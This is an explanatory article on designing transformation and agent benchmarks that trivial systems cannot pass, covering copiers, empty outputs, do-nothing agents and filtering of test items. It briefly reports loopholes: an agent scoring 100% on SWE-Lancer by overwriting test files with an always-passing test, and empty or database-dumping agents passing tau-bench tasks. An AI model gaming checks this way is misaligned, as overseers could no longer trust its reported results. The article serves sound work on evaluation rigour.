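# Designing evaluations that an unchanged input cannot pass

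## What an unchanged output is and why it can score well

A transformation task gives a system an input and an instruction to change one property of it, called the target attribute, while keeping everything else the same. The target attribute might be formality, when a language model rewrites a casual message in formal English; emotion, when a speech model makes a neutral recording sound happy; or colour, when an image editor turns a blue car red. Researchers compare these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring the outputs.

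A system can respond to any test item by returning the input unchanged, which is called the identity output. A system that always does this needs none of the skill under test, yet it gets a respectable score on many benchmarks and outscores systems built for the task on some. It scores well because most of a correct answer on these benchmarks is identical to the input.

### Three demands on every output

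Evaluators of text, speech and images use much the same three criteria. Target success is whether, or how far, the system made the requested change. Preservation is whether, or how far, everything else stayed the same. Quality is how fluent, natural or free of defects the output is, regardless of the instruction.

The text version comes from style transfer, the field that studies rewriting text in another style. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, list its traditional evaluation dimensions as style strength, content preservation and fluency. A formal rewrite of "Hey, can you send me the report by Friday?" has to sound formal, still request the same report by the same day, and be good English. Some definitions of fluency favour leaving the text unchanged. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025), a nine-language benchmark for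 rewriting toxic messages in civil language, defines fluency as natural language or, at minimum, language no worse than the original, which an unchanged copy always satisfies.

*SpeechEditBench* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) pairs 4,700 English and Chinese recordings with editing instructions. When the instruction is to make a voice happy, target success means that a judge model classifies the output as happy, and preservation success means that the output still contains the expected words. Joint success requires both in the same output. The preservation check covers only the words, so a system could replace the speaker's voice with a stranger's and still pass it. The benchmark also has no general score for naturalness, so it measures only two of the three demands.

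*Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) uses all three criteria for images, under the names instruction awareness, visual consistency and visual quality. The car must be red, the street behind it and the car's shape must be unchanged, and there must be no smears or warped wheels.

Whether the demands conflict depends on the task. Pang (2019), in *The Daunting Task of Real-World Textual Style Transfer Auto-Evaluation*, summarises earlier work as finding all three inversely correlated. Pauli and colleagues found that human ratings of style strength and content preservation rose together in four of five datasets, though only weakly in one of the four. The ratings moved in opposite directions in the fifth, where the task was to turn positive text negative or the reverse. They guess that two effects compete: a capable system does well on everything at once, and a large change of style tends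 to damage content. A system that copies its input avoids that damage because it changes nothing.

### Four systems and one hundred emails

Suppose a benchmark consists of 100 well-written, plainly informal emails, and the instruction each time is to make the email formal. Four systems take the test. The copier returns every email unchanged. The random system ignores the email and returns a formal one from some collection. The timid editor makes only small changes, such as replacing a greeting or a contraction. The good editor rewrites the whole email in a formal register and keeps its facts. The scores below are invented.

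| System | Target success | Preservation | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Random formal email | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Timid editor | 10 | 95 | 90 |
| Good editor | 85 | 85 | 90 |

Target success here is the percentage of outputs that count as formal. Preservation is the average similarity between output and input, and quality is the average fluency rating, both out of 100.

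The copier and the random system each have full marks in two of the three columns, while the good editor has full marks in none. A plain average of the three columns gives the copier 66.7 and the timid editor 65, so a system that made ten emails formal ranks below one that made none formal. *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* (Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer, 2020) reports the same uneven pattern of scores for a real copier run on formality data.

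The good editor's score of 85 for preservation doesn't necessarily mean it lost any facts. Similarity to the input drops whenever the wording changes, and making an email formal changes its wording.

### How the scores are computed

A reference answer is a correct output written in advance for the item, usually by a person. For the message about the report, it might be "Could you please send me the report by Friday?" The simplest way to compare an output with a reference is to count shared words. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and n-gram overlap is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. BLEU, a machine translation measure, calculates the overlap for runs of one to four words, multiplies the four fractions and takes the fourth root, with a deduction if the output is shorter than the reference. People usually report it on a scale from 0 to 100.

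Return the message about the report unchanged, ignore capitals and punctuation, and 7 of its 9 words occur in the reference, along with 5 of its 8 two-word runs, 4 of its 7 three-word runs and 3 of its 6 four-word runs:

(7/9 × 5/8 × 4/7 × 3/6)^(1/4) ≈ 0.61

The unchanged input therefore gets a BLEU of 61. A good formal rewrite, "I would be grateful to receive the report by Friday," has fractions of 4/10, 3/9, 2/8 and 1/7, which give it a BLEU of 26. It scores lower because its formal phrasing differs from the reference's, while the unchanged input contains every word that the reference kept. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 23 style transfer papers and found that 15 measured similarity of meaning with n-gram metrics of this kind against references, often together with BLEU against the input, which gives an unchanged output a score of 100.

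Classifier accuracy is the usual measure of target success in text. A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to sort sentences into styles such as formal and informal, and a transfer system's accuracy is the percentage of its outputs that the classifier puts in the target style. This is the only common text measure on which the copier does badly. The random system scores 100 because accuracy doesn't measure whether an output keeps the meaning of the input.

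Embedding similarity is meant to compare meaning instead of wording. A neural network turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, its embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two sentences is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point the same way. An identity output has the same embedding as its input, so its similarity to the input is exactly 1. The same method works on other media. *VoxCanvas-41M* (2026) describes a speech-editing measure that compares the speaker embeddings of the source and edited recordings. These embeddings represent the sound of a person's voice, so a copied recording matches its source perfectly.

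Word error rate is the standard check on whether speech kept its words. Speech recognition software transcribes the output, and the evaluator counts the wrong, missing and extra words and divides by the number of words in the expected transcript. Zhang and colleagues count the words as preserved if the rate is at most 10%, which is strict for short recordings because a nine-word message fails with a single misheard word (11%). When the request is to change the emotion or speaking style, an unchanged recording can fail this check only if the software mishears it. When the request is to change some of the words, evaluators can use a variant that *VoxCanvas-41M* calls no-edit word error rate, which is meant to measure only the words outside the requested edit.

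### Why copying pays

Under all of the similarity measures above, an unchanged input matches itself completely and already resembles the reference a good deal. Any edit can only lower the similarity to the input, but it may raise or lower the similarity to the reference, depending on whether the system happens to pick the same words as the reference writer.

Pauli and colleagues point out that a measure that compares source and rewrite without accounting for the requested change cannot distinguish a change of style from an error in content. Its preservation score therefore falls as the style changes more.

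Speech researchers have described the same effect when explaining unexpected results in their own work. *A Unified Neural Codec Language Model for Selective Editable Text to Speech* (2026) reports slightly lower speaker similarity for its system than for the baselines. It partly attributes this to strong emotion, which alters the acoustics of a voice and lowers the similarity score even when the voice is still largely recognisable as the same person's. In *Designed Vocalizations Dataset* (2026), a model converts voices into sound-designed, non-human ones. Word error rates were lower on source recordings that were new to the model, although these were expected to be harder. The paper speculates that the model converted those recordings less, leaving speech that was closer to the original and easier for the recogniser to transcribe. If so, the model scored better because it did less of the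 conversion it was meant to do.

An unchanged output also tends to score well on quality, because the inputs in most benchmarks are things that people wrote, recorded or photographed, and current systems still leave traces when they alter them. Listeners in the tests for *NaturalVoices* (2025) gave the original recordings high ratings for quality and gave lower ratings to speech that had gone through emotional voice conversion. A system that returned the recording unchanged would get the original's rating. This advantage shrinks as generators improve, and it disappears when the inputs are poor, as in noise removal.

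If an image edit should change only a car that fills a tenth of the photograph, nine tenths of the pixels in a correct output are the same as in the input. In *Beyond Plausibility*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) could measure this overlap exactly because they built their 1,740 test items from the source code of graphics, charts, web pages and slides, which gave them an exact target image for each item. They score each output from 0 to 100 on four axes: fidelity to the requested result, preservation of the rest, whether the changes fall in the right region, and whether the amount of change is right. An unchanged input scores 100 on preservation and 0 on the other three.

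The real editors tested show a similar tendency. Of the eleven, FLUX.1-Kontext had the best preservation score, 91.6, but the lowest scores for amount of change and region, and the second-lowest for fidelity, 3.8. GPT-Image-2, by far the best editor overall, scored 84.5 on preservation. Anyone choosing by preservation alone would have picked one of the least effective editors in the set.

*Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 58 approaches on harder instructions, where the system has to work out what the result should look like. Recent models did well on consistent appearance and visual plausibility, but carrying out the instruction remained the main difficulty. Two of the three scores have therefore become easy to get, and a system that returns its input unchanged gets both without editing anything, though these results don't mean that the recent models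 do this.

The copier's 100 for preservation is a correct measurement, because nothing that should have stayed the same has changed. For one part of the preservation score, *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* instructs its judge model to award the full 5 out of 5 if the system was supposed to recolour an object and left it identical, since the judge's duty is to "prevent destruction," not to "check execution." A separate score covers execution. The preservation score becomes misleading when somebody reads it as evidence of editing skill, or adds it to the other scores as if the points were interchangeable.

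### Partial copies, empty outputs and constant outputs

A system can also copy most of the input and change a little, as the timid editor does. This partial copying is harder to catch than an identity output because a check for exact equality does not detect it. *From Evaluation to Evolution* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the instruction had more than one target. The output had the required silver boots, but a ceramic ornament that should also have changed had not. Preservation and visual quality both scored 5 out of 5, while the edit itself scored 2 after the judge model went through a checklist item by item. The overall score was 1.95 because the paper's formula gives the edit 60% of the weight and subtracts a further penalty for failures specific to the type of task. With equal weights and no penalty, it would have been 4.

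An empty output is a blank message or, for an agent, no action. In text it is nearly the opposite of a copy, since it preserves nothing of the input. For a software agent, an empty output can also be an unchanged one. An agent that does nothing leaves the files or bookings as they were, and it passes if they should have been left alone. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

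A constant output is the same response to every input. Krishna and colleagues imagine a system for turning modern English into Shakespeare's that always replies "Wherefore art thou Romeo?" It would score high on style and fluency but fail on meaning. The random system in the email example shows the same pattern of scores, but its outputs vary, so a search for repeated answers would miss it. A constant output can therefore pass a benchmark that measures only target success, just as copying can pass one that measures only preservation.

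### Faults in the metric and faults in the test items

Suppose the copier's target success on the hundred emails were 20 instead of 0. The classifier may have mistaken 20 informal emails for formal ones, which is a flaw in the metric that a better classifier would fix. Or 20 of the emails may already have been formal, in which case the classifier is right and the flaw is in the test items. Improving the metric would not help then, because the unchanged input is an acceptable answer for those 20 emails.

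Zhu and colleagues make this distinction for agent benchmarks. Outcome validity means that a positive result indicates success at the task. SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, falls short here because a faulty repair can pass its tests. Task validity means that a system can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. The τ-bench result shows a flaw in task validity. The empty agent passed tasks that were deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that allows no changes, and an agent could pass these without knowing anything about ticket rules. Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, seven had flaws in outcome validity and seven in task validity, so at least four had both.

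In a comparison of sentiment transfer systems that Pang discussed, untouched sentences had a higher BLEU against human references than any system's output. Pang wrote that either the systems were no better than copying or BLEU by itself is not a good measure of style transfer. A classifier labeled most of the better systems' outputs as being in the target style, but almost none of the untouched sentences, which suggests the second explanation.

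It is not always easy to tell why an unchanged sentence passes. The formality classifier that Krishna and colleagues trained was right about 94.8% of test sentences, and the remaining 5.2% counted as successes for their copier. Some of those are presumably classifier mistakes, but others may be sentences labeled "informal" that anybody would read as formal. The percentage is the same either way, so the only way to find out is to read the sentences.

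## Running the trivial systems before any real one

Krishna and colleagues scored a copier alongside their real systems, so they knew how often an unchanged sentence passed their formality check. Anyone building a transformation benchmark can likewise score trivial systems before testing any models. A trivial system follows a fixed rule that needs none of the skill under test. It takes a few lines of code to write, and its score shows how many points a system can get without that skill.

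### The procedure

Start by listing the trivial systems that suit the task. For the hundred informal emails, the list might look like this:

| Trivial system | What it does with an email | Scoring fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy | Returns it unchanged | Credit for preservation without any change |
| Partial copy | Makes half of it formal and copies the rest | Full credit for an edit that stops halfway |
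| Empty output | Returns a blank message | Missing text that counts as free of errors |
| Hedging | Keeps it and adds a phrase such as "if I may put it so" | A judge that takes vague additions for the requested change |
| Truncation | Makes the first two sentences formal and drops the rest | Sentences that escape scoring because they are gone |
| Find and replace | Swaps words from a fixed list, such as "hey" for "dear" | Items that need no understanding of the text |
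| Random target example | Returns some other formal email | Credit for style without the content |

Testing only the copier is not enough, because a benchmark that gives it a low score may still give another trivial system a high one. For example, a rule that gives 0 to any output identical to its input does not penalize an output that differs by one comma. If the benchmark averages target success and preservation separately over the test set, the trivial systems should also include one that copies some emails and returns random formal emails for the rest.

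The next step is to decide how much each system may score and write it down before running anything. Most of these bounds follow from how the measures work. The copier should get exactly 100 for preservation, and its target success should be no higher than the rate at which the classifier mistakes informal emails for formal ones. The blank message should get 0 for both. The bounds should be written first because people are good at explaining surprises away. If the copier's target success is 20, somebody who wrote down no bound may decide that sounds about right, when they would have looked for the cause if they had written down 5.

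The outputs then go through the same code that will score the real systems, with the same file loading, transcription and judge prompts. The copier's row should come from this run rather than from theory, because the run is meant to find where the code and the theory disagree. If the software compresses every system's audio before transcribing it, it has to compress the copied recordings too. Their word error rate then measures the speech recogniser's own errors. The reference answers should also be scored, because if they don't come close to full marks, the scorer is rejecting correct outputs.

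Finally, the main results table should include the trivial systems' scores. A model's score of 40% is impressive if a system that copies its input unchanged scores 2%, but nearly worthless if that system scores 38%. Readers can't tell which is the case unless the table shows both scores.

### EditPropBench and its eight probes

In *EditPropBench*, Kruthof (2026) took most of these steps for a manuscript-editing benchmark. The task is to change one fact in a scientific paper and correct every other sentence that depends on it. Suppose a manuscript describes a collection of 215 documents and the instruction changes the number to 80. The sentence that gives the number has to change, and so does a sentence that calls the collection "medium-scale" and another that calls it "neither tiny nor sprawling."

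Nobody has a complete list of such dependencies for real papers, so Kruthof generated synthetic ones. A program writes sentences from a graph of facts and records which facts each sentence depends on. A language model then rewrites the sentences in more natural prose. The main set has 122 items based on 89 manuscripts, with an average of 15.6 dependent sentences per item.

Each sentence belongs to one of three groups, and each group has its own measure:

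- *Local edit success* is the share of direct-target sentences, the ones that state the edited fact itself, that now have the new value.
- *Ripple adherence* is the share of dependent sentences that the system updated correctly. This is the headline score.
- *Collateral damage* is the share of unrelated sentences that the system damaged, so lower is better.

In an invented example, a manuscript has 2 direct targets, 16 dependent sentences and 20 unrelated ones. An editor that corrects both targets and 12 dependent sentences but spoils one unrelated sentence scores 1.00 on targets, 0.75 on dependent sentences and 0.05 on collateral damage. A copier scores 0 on all three, which is the worst possible score on the first two and the best on collateral damage.

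The scorer first runs a matcher, which checks that the sentence contains the new value or a listed synonym and no longer contains the old value. If the matcher gives no credit, the scorer runs a judge model on the sentence three times to determine whether it now expresses the new fact. When Kruthof scored the strongest model on its 461 hardest sentences, the matcher accounted for 30 of the successes and the judge for 295. Anything the judge wrongly accepts could therefore earn a lot of undeserved credit, so two of the probes only insert hedging clauses.

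Seven of the eight probes are a full copy, two partial copies, an empty document, two versions of the hedger and a truncator that returns only an early part of the manuscript. Kruthof preregistered a bound for each probe and ran them all at three sizes of test set. A "pass" below means that the trivial system stayed within its bound, which is a good result for the metric.

| Probe | Requirement | Pilot | Scaled | Full set |
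|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | Collateral damage at most 0.10 | pass | pass | pass |
| Full copy | Gap score at most 0.05 | pass | pass | pass |
| Half copy | Gap score at most 0.05 | pass | pass | pass |
| Hedging, version 2 | Upper confidence limit at most +0.05 | pass | pass | pass |
| Hedging, version 3 | Upper confidence limit at most +0.05 | pass | pass | pass |
| Truncation | Upper confidence limit at most +0.05 | pass | pass | indeterminate |
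| Three-quarter copy | Upper confidence limit within its bound | pass | indeterminate | indeterminate |
| Empty document | Local edit success exactly 0 | pass | pass | pass |

The eighth probe changes the value in the direct-target sentences and copies everything else. It scored 0.041 on ripple adherence, the headline score, so a system gets almost no credit for making only the edit that the instruction states explicitly.

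No probe failed. "Indeterminate" means that the probe made too few of the direct edits for an informative comparison. Kruthof's main text mentions this verdict only for the truncator, but the three-quarter copy also has it at both larger sizes. That gap is more worrying because real models fail here by partial copying. The strongest model plainly failed on 111 of the 461 hard sentences, and it left most of those 111 unchanged.

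### A gap score that is zero for two opposite reasons

The gap score in the table is meant to catch a system that updates the number and leaves the rest of the manuscript contradicting it. It compares local edit success (LES) with a global consistency score (GCS) for the whole manuscript:

gap = max(0, LES − GCS) × σ((LES − 0.7) / 0.05)

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Here it works as a gate. It is about 0.02 when local edit success is 0.5, exactly 0.5 at 0.7, and about 0.98 at 0.9. Four invented systems show the result:

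| System | Local edit success | Global consistency | Gap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 0 | any value | 0 |
| Editor that makes half the direct edits | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Editor that changes only the number | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Perfect editor | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The formula exposes the third system, as intended, but gives the copier and the perfect editor the same score. Kruthof explains the gate as a way to stop systems that avoid editing from looking coherent, yet multiplying by a number close to 0 pushes their gap towards a perfect editor's. The gap score only makes sense alongside local edit success, where the copier's 0 distinguishes it from the perfect editor.

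The copier's "pass" on the gap score is weak evidence because the formula returns 0 whenever local edit success is 0. That check could fail only if the scorer credited an untouched manuscript with edits. Checking that the copier's local edit success and ripple adherence are both 0 tests for this error directly.

### The bound that moved

An unchanged manuscript has no damaged sentences, so the copier's collateral damage should be exactly 0. Kruthof originally allowed up to 0.05 but raised the limit to 0.10 before the public release, because the judge had wrongly marked one of the 122 copied manuscripts as damaged. The other bounds stayed the same.

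Moving a preregistered bound after seeing a result partly defeats the purpose of preregistering it, although Kruthof disclosed and explained the change. The average damage over the 122 copied manuscripts was only 0.007, but if none was above 0.10, at least eight must have had some reported damage, so the judge probably made smaller mistakes elsewhere too.

A better fix would have been to compare each unrelated sentence with the original before calling the judge, and to record no damage if the two are identical. The bound could then have stayed at 0.05 or dropped to 0. This check would also have removed the same errors from the real systems' scores, since a good editor leaves most unrelated sentences untouched and the judge can misread those too. The copier's correct damage score is 0, so any damage it shows is the judge's error rate on unchanged text.

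The probes also need to be rerun whenever the scoring changes. In some items the correct revision is to delete a sentence, but the first version of the scorer gives no credit for doing so. Kruthof plans to give credit in the next version. That change is fair, but an empty document will then score as correct on every sentence that should have been deleted.

### The next simplest system after copying

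Kruthof also ran a find-and-replace program that doesn't interpret the text. It replaces the old value and its standard label with the new ones throughout the manuscript, so "medium-scale" becomes "small-scale".

On the 461 hard sentences, find-and-replace has a ripple adherence of 0, while five language models range from 0.148 to 0.705. The 0 is guaranteed because the hard set contains only sentences whose wording a substitution table can't fix. Kruthof therefore treats the comparison as a basic sanity check and also reports one on a mixed set that includes the easy sentences.

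On the mixed set, find-and-replace scores 0.750. Of the four models tested there, the best, GPT-5 mini, scores 0.904, and the weakest, Claude Haiku 4.5, scores 0.773, only 2.2 points ahead of find-and-replace. If the only trivial system in the table were the copier, which scores about 0, Haiku would seem to have mastered most of the task. The models' advantage is in the harder sentences, and about three quarters of the dependent sentences in the main set just repeat the number or the standard label.

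Both comparisons are needed because the hard set alone exaggerates the lead the models would have over simple software on a whole manuscript, while the mixed set alone hides how much the two differ on sentences that need understanding. In other media, the equivalent of find-and-replace might be a fixed rise in pitch for "make the voice happy" or a red tint over the whole photograph for "make the car red". If such a filter scores nearly as well as the real systems, the benchmark mostly measures whether they can apply a filter.

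### The agent that did nothing

The best-known failure of this kind comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), which tests software agents on customer service. A language model plays the customer, and the agent can read and change a database. The airline part has 50 tasks, such as rebooking a flight or cancelling a reservation, and a written policy that the agent must follow.

The score for a task is the product of two checks, each worth 0 or 1, so the agent has to pass both. The first compares the final database with the correct one. The second searches the agent's messages for any information the customer had to receive, such as a refund amount.

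Suppose a customer wants to cancel a ticket that the policy says can't be cancelled. The agent should look up the ticket, read the rule and refuse, so the correct final database is the same as the starting one. If the task lists no required information, the second check has nothing to search for and passes automatically. An agent that returns an empty message and stops gets 1 × 1 = 1, the same score as an agent that did everything right.

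The empty agent that Zhu and colleagues tested passed 19 of the 50 airline tasks, or 38%. Yao and colleagues had reported that an agent based on GPT-4o, then a leading model, passed about 35% of the same tasks. The empty agent passed only 6% of the retail tasks, where far fewer requests are impossible. Anyone could have predicted the 38% without running an agent, by counting the airline tasks whose answer key contains no database changes and no required information.

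Doing nothing looks even better on τ-bench's measure of reliability, which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. Real agents' scores fall as k grows. The GPT-4o agent succeeded on about 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt, but on only about 25% in all eight attempts. The do-nothing agent behaves identically every time, so its score stays at 38% for any k.

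The problem persists with stronger models. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a comparison of agents on many benchmarks, tested 14 models on the same 50 airline tasks with one general-purpose agent program. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54% of the tasks, but GPT-5 passed 30%, o3 20% and DeepSeek R1 10%. At least seven of the 14 models scored below the do-nothing agent, which passes 19 tasks. DeepSeek R1 passed only 5, so it failed at least 14 tasks that it could have passed by doing nothing. Including the do-nothing agent in the results table would have shown readers that many of these scores needed a closer look. It would not have shown that GPT-5 was less capable than an empty program, because GPT-5 may have passed tasks that required real bookings. Checking that requires separate scores for tasks that need a change and tasks that don't.

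Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that sends the customer the entire database. It passed 40% of airline tasks and 9.6% of retail tasks, slightly more than the agent that does nothing, because the second check only tests whether the required text appears somewhere in the agent's messages. If the required text is the figure "4," almost any long message contains it. Requiring every agent to give some answer would have failed the empty agent but not this one.

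### What the Agentic Benchmark Checklist asks for

Zhu and colleagues turned these and similar findings into a list of 43 items, published as UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*. The last item is whether a benchmark reports the results of trivial agents, "e.g., one that does nothing." Several earlier items are meant to prevent such agents from passing. The correct final state should be too complex for a trivial change to produce, the answer should be hard to guess, and listing every possible answer should not work. The checklist also includes an oracle solver, a program that completes every task correctly, which tests whether the scorer accepts correct work.

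Nine of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues graded reported no results for a trivial agent. The exception was GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, which got credit for including results from a search engine. A search engine is a simple baseline, but it does much more than an agent that takes no action.

Zhu and colleagues also wrote sample wording for the 13 items on how a benchmark reports its results. The sample for the last item describes a do-nothing agent that scores 0% and concludes that this confirms the evaluation is rigorous. That conclusion is too strong, because the score rules out only one way of passing without the skill. In SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, they found that an agent could score 100% by overwriting the test files with a test that always passes. Running a do-nothing agent would not reveal this, so the other trivial systems are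 used to test for more ways of passing.

The kind of fault in τ-bench is less clear. Zhu and colleagues describe the 38% as a failure of task validity in their prose, but in their grading sheet they give τ-bench full marks for task validity and record the fault under outcome validity, because the check accepts a task nobody has solved. The second description is more useful for repairing the benchmark. Refusing an impossible request is part of an airline agent's job, so the tasks are worth keeping, but they need a check that the agent refused.

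### How τ-bench stands now

The benchmark has had two successors, τ²-bench in June 2025 and τ³-bench in March 2026. The newer task files include what the original lacked, a written statement of how the agent should behave. One example in *tau2 bench*, a documentation page for the evaluation tool EvalScope, has an empty list of actions and an empty list of required information, but states that the agent should refuse to proceed with the cancellation. A judge model could check the conversation against that statement.

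In the airline tasks, however, it does not count towards the score. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) documents the scoring rules for each release. In version 0.2.0, from October 2025, the airline score was still the database check multiplied by the required-information check. Version 1.0.0 came out on 18 March 2026, the date Barres, first author of τ²-bench, gives for the release of τ³-bench. That version added judged statements to the scoring of retail tasks, but only 40 of the 114 tasks have any, so the database check alone decides the other 74. The airline tasks kept the same two checks.

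The stricter scoring was applied to the retail tasks, where the do-nothing agent had passed 6%. The airline tasks, where it had passed 38%, still use the rule that allowed this. An agent that apologises to every customer and never accesses the database should still pass any airline task with no correct actions and no required information. The percentage may no longer be 38, because the same release changed the correct actions or the customer's instructions in some tasks, but anyone can count the qualifying tasks in the current files.

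Sierra's release announcement, *𝜏³-Bench*, describes other repairs. It credits an audit by Amazon and contributions from Anthropic, among others, with correcting wrong answer keys, removing ambiguities and tightening the evaluation criteria. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard set aside 24 of the original 50 airline tasks. Its *τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists the reasons as wrong answer keys, keys that contradict the airline's policy, unclear descriptions and travel dates in the past. The empty agent still passes refusal tasks that have none of these faults.

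People still use the airline tasks. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build and improve agents, copied the τ² airline scoring exactly so that its results would be comparable. A judge model rates whether the agent followed the policy, but the rating does not count toward the score. OpenRouter, a company that routes requests between model providers, maintains a *τ²-Bench* page that had GPT-5.1 in the lead with 80.0% on 20 November 2026. OpenRouter uses the test to compare providers of the same model, and a high do-nothing score does less harm there because it is the same for all of them. When comparing agents, it matters a lot whether an 80% result sits above a do-nothing score of 0% or about 38%.

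### A model that nobody had edited

A trivial row can also expose a bug in the experiment itself. In knowledge editing, researchers change a single fact that a language model has learned, such as who runs a company, and try to leave everything else it has learned unchanged. The input to this task is a model, so the identity output is the original, unedited model.

Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, describes how a researcher can test that by accident. EasyEdit, a widely used software library, has a setting called sequential_edit. With the setting off, the library makes the edit and then restores the model's original weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, before the researcher can test it. Any questions the researcher then asks go to the unedited model. No error message appears, and the results table lists the unedited model's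 scores under the editing method's name. Singh therefore ran every experiment with the setting on, and saved and restored the weights in separate code.

The defence is to score the original model as one of the systems under test. If an editing method's scores match the original's to the last digit, the edit almost certainly never reached the model that answered the questions. The editing software's own report is a poor substitute for this check, because it may measure success before it restores the weights. Singh found a large gap between reported success and the model's output, though with a different cause. By EasyEdit's internal measure, WISE, a method that stores edits in a side memory, succeeded on 141 of 147 edits, but its accuracy was 66.67% when Singh scored the text the model generated. Singh attributes the difference to the step that determines, during generation, whether WISE consults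 its side memory.

An identity row is most informative when the unedited model gets some answers right. On CounterFact, a test built from false facts, unedited GPT-J scored 0.004 for edit success and had a perfect score for leaving neighbouring facts alone. GRACE, another editing method, scored 0 for edit success and had the same perfect score. These results are so close that GRACE's could easily have come from a model whose original weights had been restored. On a second dataset, zsRE, the unedited model scored 0.2248 for edit success because it already knew or guessed some of the answers, while GRACE scored 0.0126. A model with its original weights would have stayed near 0.22, so GRACE must have changed something, even if for the worse.

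Singh's results on RippleEdits are harder to read without the unedited row. This test asks whether the consequences of an edit spread to related questions (propagation) and whether unrelated facts about the same subject survive (preservation). These are some of the scores for the Qwen2.5-7B model:

| Method | Propagation | Preservation | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.0425 | 0.3716 | 0.1522 |
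| WISE | 0.0505 | 0.3254 | 0.1421 |
| ROME | 0.1646 | 0.1067 | 0.1453 |
| New fact supplied in the prompt | 0.4533 | 0.4076 | 0.4381 |

WISE and ROME, a method that rewrites some of the model's weights, both have slightly worse combined scores than the unedited model, but for different reasons. WISE's separate scores are close to the unedited model's, which is also what the restored-weights bug would produce. But Singh had verified in every run that the edit was in place, so the scores were close because the edit hardly spread. ROME's edits spread further but eliminated most of the preservation score.

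The unedited model in the first row scores 0.3716 on preservation, even though it has preserved everything. Singh's scoring checks answers against the correct facts, and the original model gets many of those wrong before anyone edits it. A method with a preservation score of 0.37 may therefore have lost nothing.

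## Choosing test items that need a change

If 20 of the 100 emails are already formal, a system that copies its input scores 20%, and real systems get the same 20 points as long as they leave those emails formal. An editor that makes few changes and succeeds on 10% of the 80 informal emails scores 8 + 20 = 28, and a good editor that succeeds on 85% of them scores 68 + 20 = 88. Including the formal emails nearly triples the weaker editor's score, from 10 to 28, and shrinks the gap between the two editors from 75 points to 60.

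Returning an input unchanged is always wrong if the benchmark keeps only items whose input has the original attribute and lacks the target attribute. This requires checking each input for both attributes before testing.

### Three questions about every input

Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling*, use this filter in SEAM-Bench, a benchmark of image edits that change one attribute. They built it to test a way of steering diffusion models, which are image generators that start from random noise and remove it step by step. Suppose the edit turns a blue bicycle red. A model that can read images, Gemma 3 27B, answers three yes-or-no questions about the input and the same three about the output:

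| Question | Input must get | Output must get |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a bicycle? | yes | yes |
| Is it blue? | yes | no |
| Is it red? | no | yes |

An unchanged picture can't pass because both colour answers have to switch. Each condition on the input removes some credit that an editor could get without changing anything. If the bicycle were red from the start, the unchanged picture would pass the red question. If it were green, the unchanged picture would pass the blue question, and an editor could pass by adding some red without removing the green.

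In SEAM-Bench, the generator under test draws its own input pictures from written descriptions, and some of them come out wrong. Of 316 planned edits, 240 had valid inputs with Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 283 with the larger SDXL, so the two generators' success rates cover partly different items. Existing pictures can also be invalid. When Gourabathina and colleagues ran the same check on PIE-Bench, an established editing benchmark with a fixed set of pictures, only 514 of 698 inputs passed. A model that returns its input unchanged would not get credit for all of the other 184, because some failed for lacking the subject or the original attribute, not for already having the target attribute.

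### Opposite edits need separate checks

SEAM-Bench also has 96 edits towards a stereotype, such as turning a female bricklayer into a man, and 96 in the opposite direction. These test whether editors do better at one kind than the other. With Stable Diffusion v1.4, 66 of the inputs for edits towards the stereotype were valid, compared with 80 for edits against it. With SDXL the numbers were 74 and 90. This is probably because the generators sometimes drew a man when given a description of a female bricklayer. That image already satisfies an instruction to make the bricklayer male, so without the filter every editor would seem better at stereotypical edits than it is.

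Filtering each direction separately still leaves two different sets of items. One method tested generates four candidates and keeps the best. With Stable Diffusion v1.4, it succeeded on 95.5% of valid edits towards stereotypes and 82.5% of those against them, a gap of 13 points. Nearly all of this apparent bias came from comparing different scenes. On the 57 scenes that had valid inputs in both directions, the gap was 1.8 points, or one scene.

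### Items that slip through

The filter relies on a classifier, and classifiers make mistakes. Suppose a benchmark builder starts with 1,000 emails, of which 200 are already formal. The classifier misses 10% of the formal ones, so 20 of them stay in. It also wrongly rejects 5% of the informal ones, which leaves 760. The finished benchmark has 780 emails, and 20 of them, or 2.6%, need no change. In general, if a share *p* of the candidates already has the target attribute, the classifier misses a share *m* of those, and it wrongly rejects a share *r* of the rest, then

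share of bad items = *pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*))

The result depends on the pool of candidates as much as on the classifier:

| Already formal | Missed | Wrongly rejected | Bad items left in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.6% |
| 60% | 10% | 5% | 13.6% |
| 20% | 37% | 37% | 12.8% |

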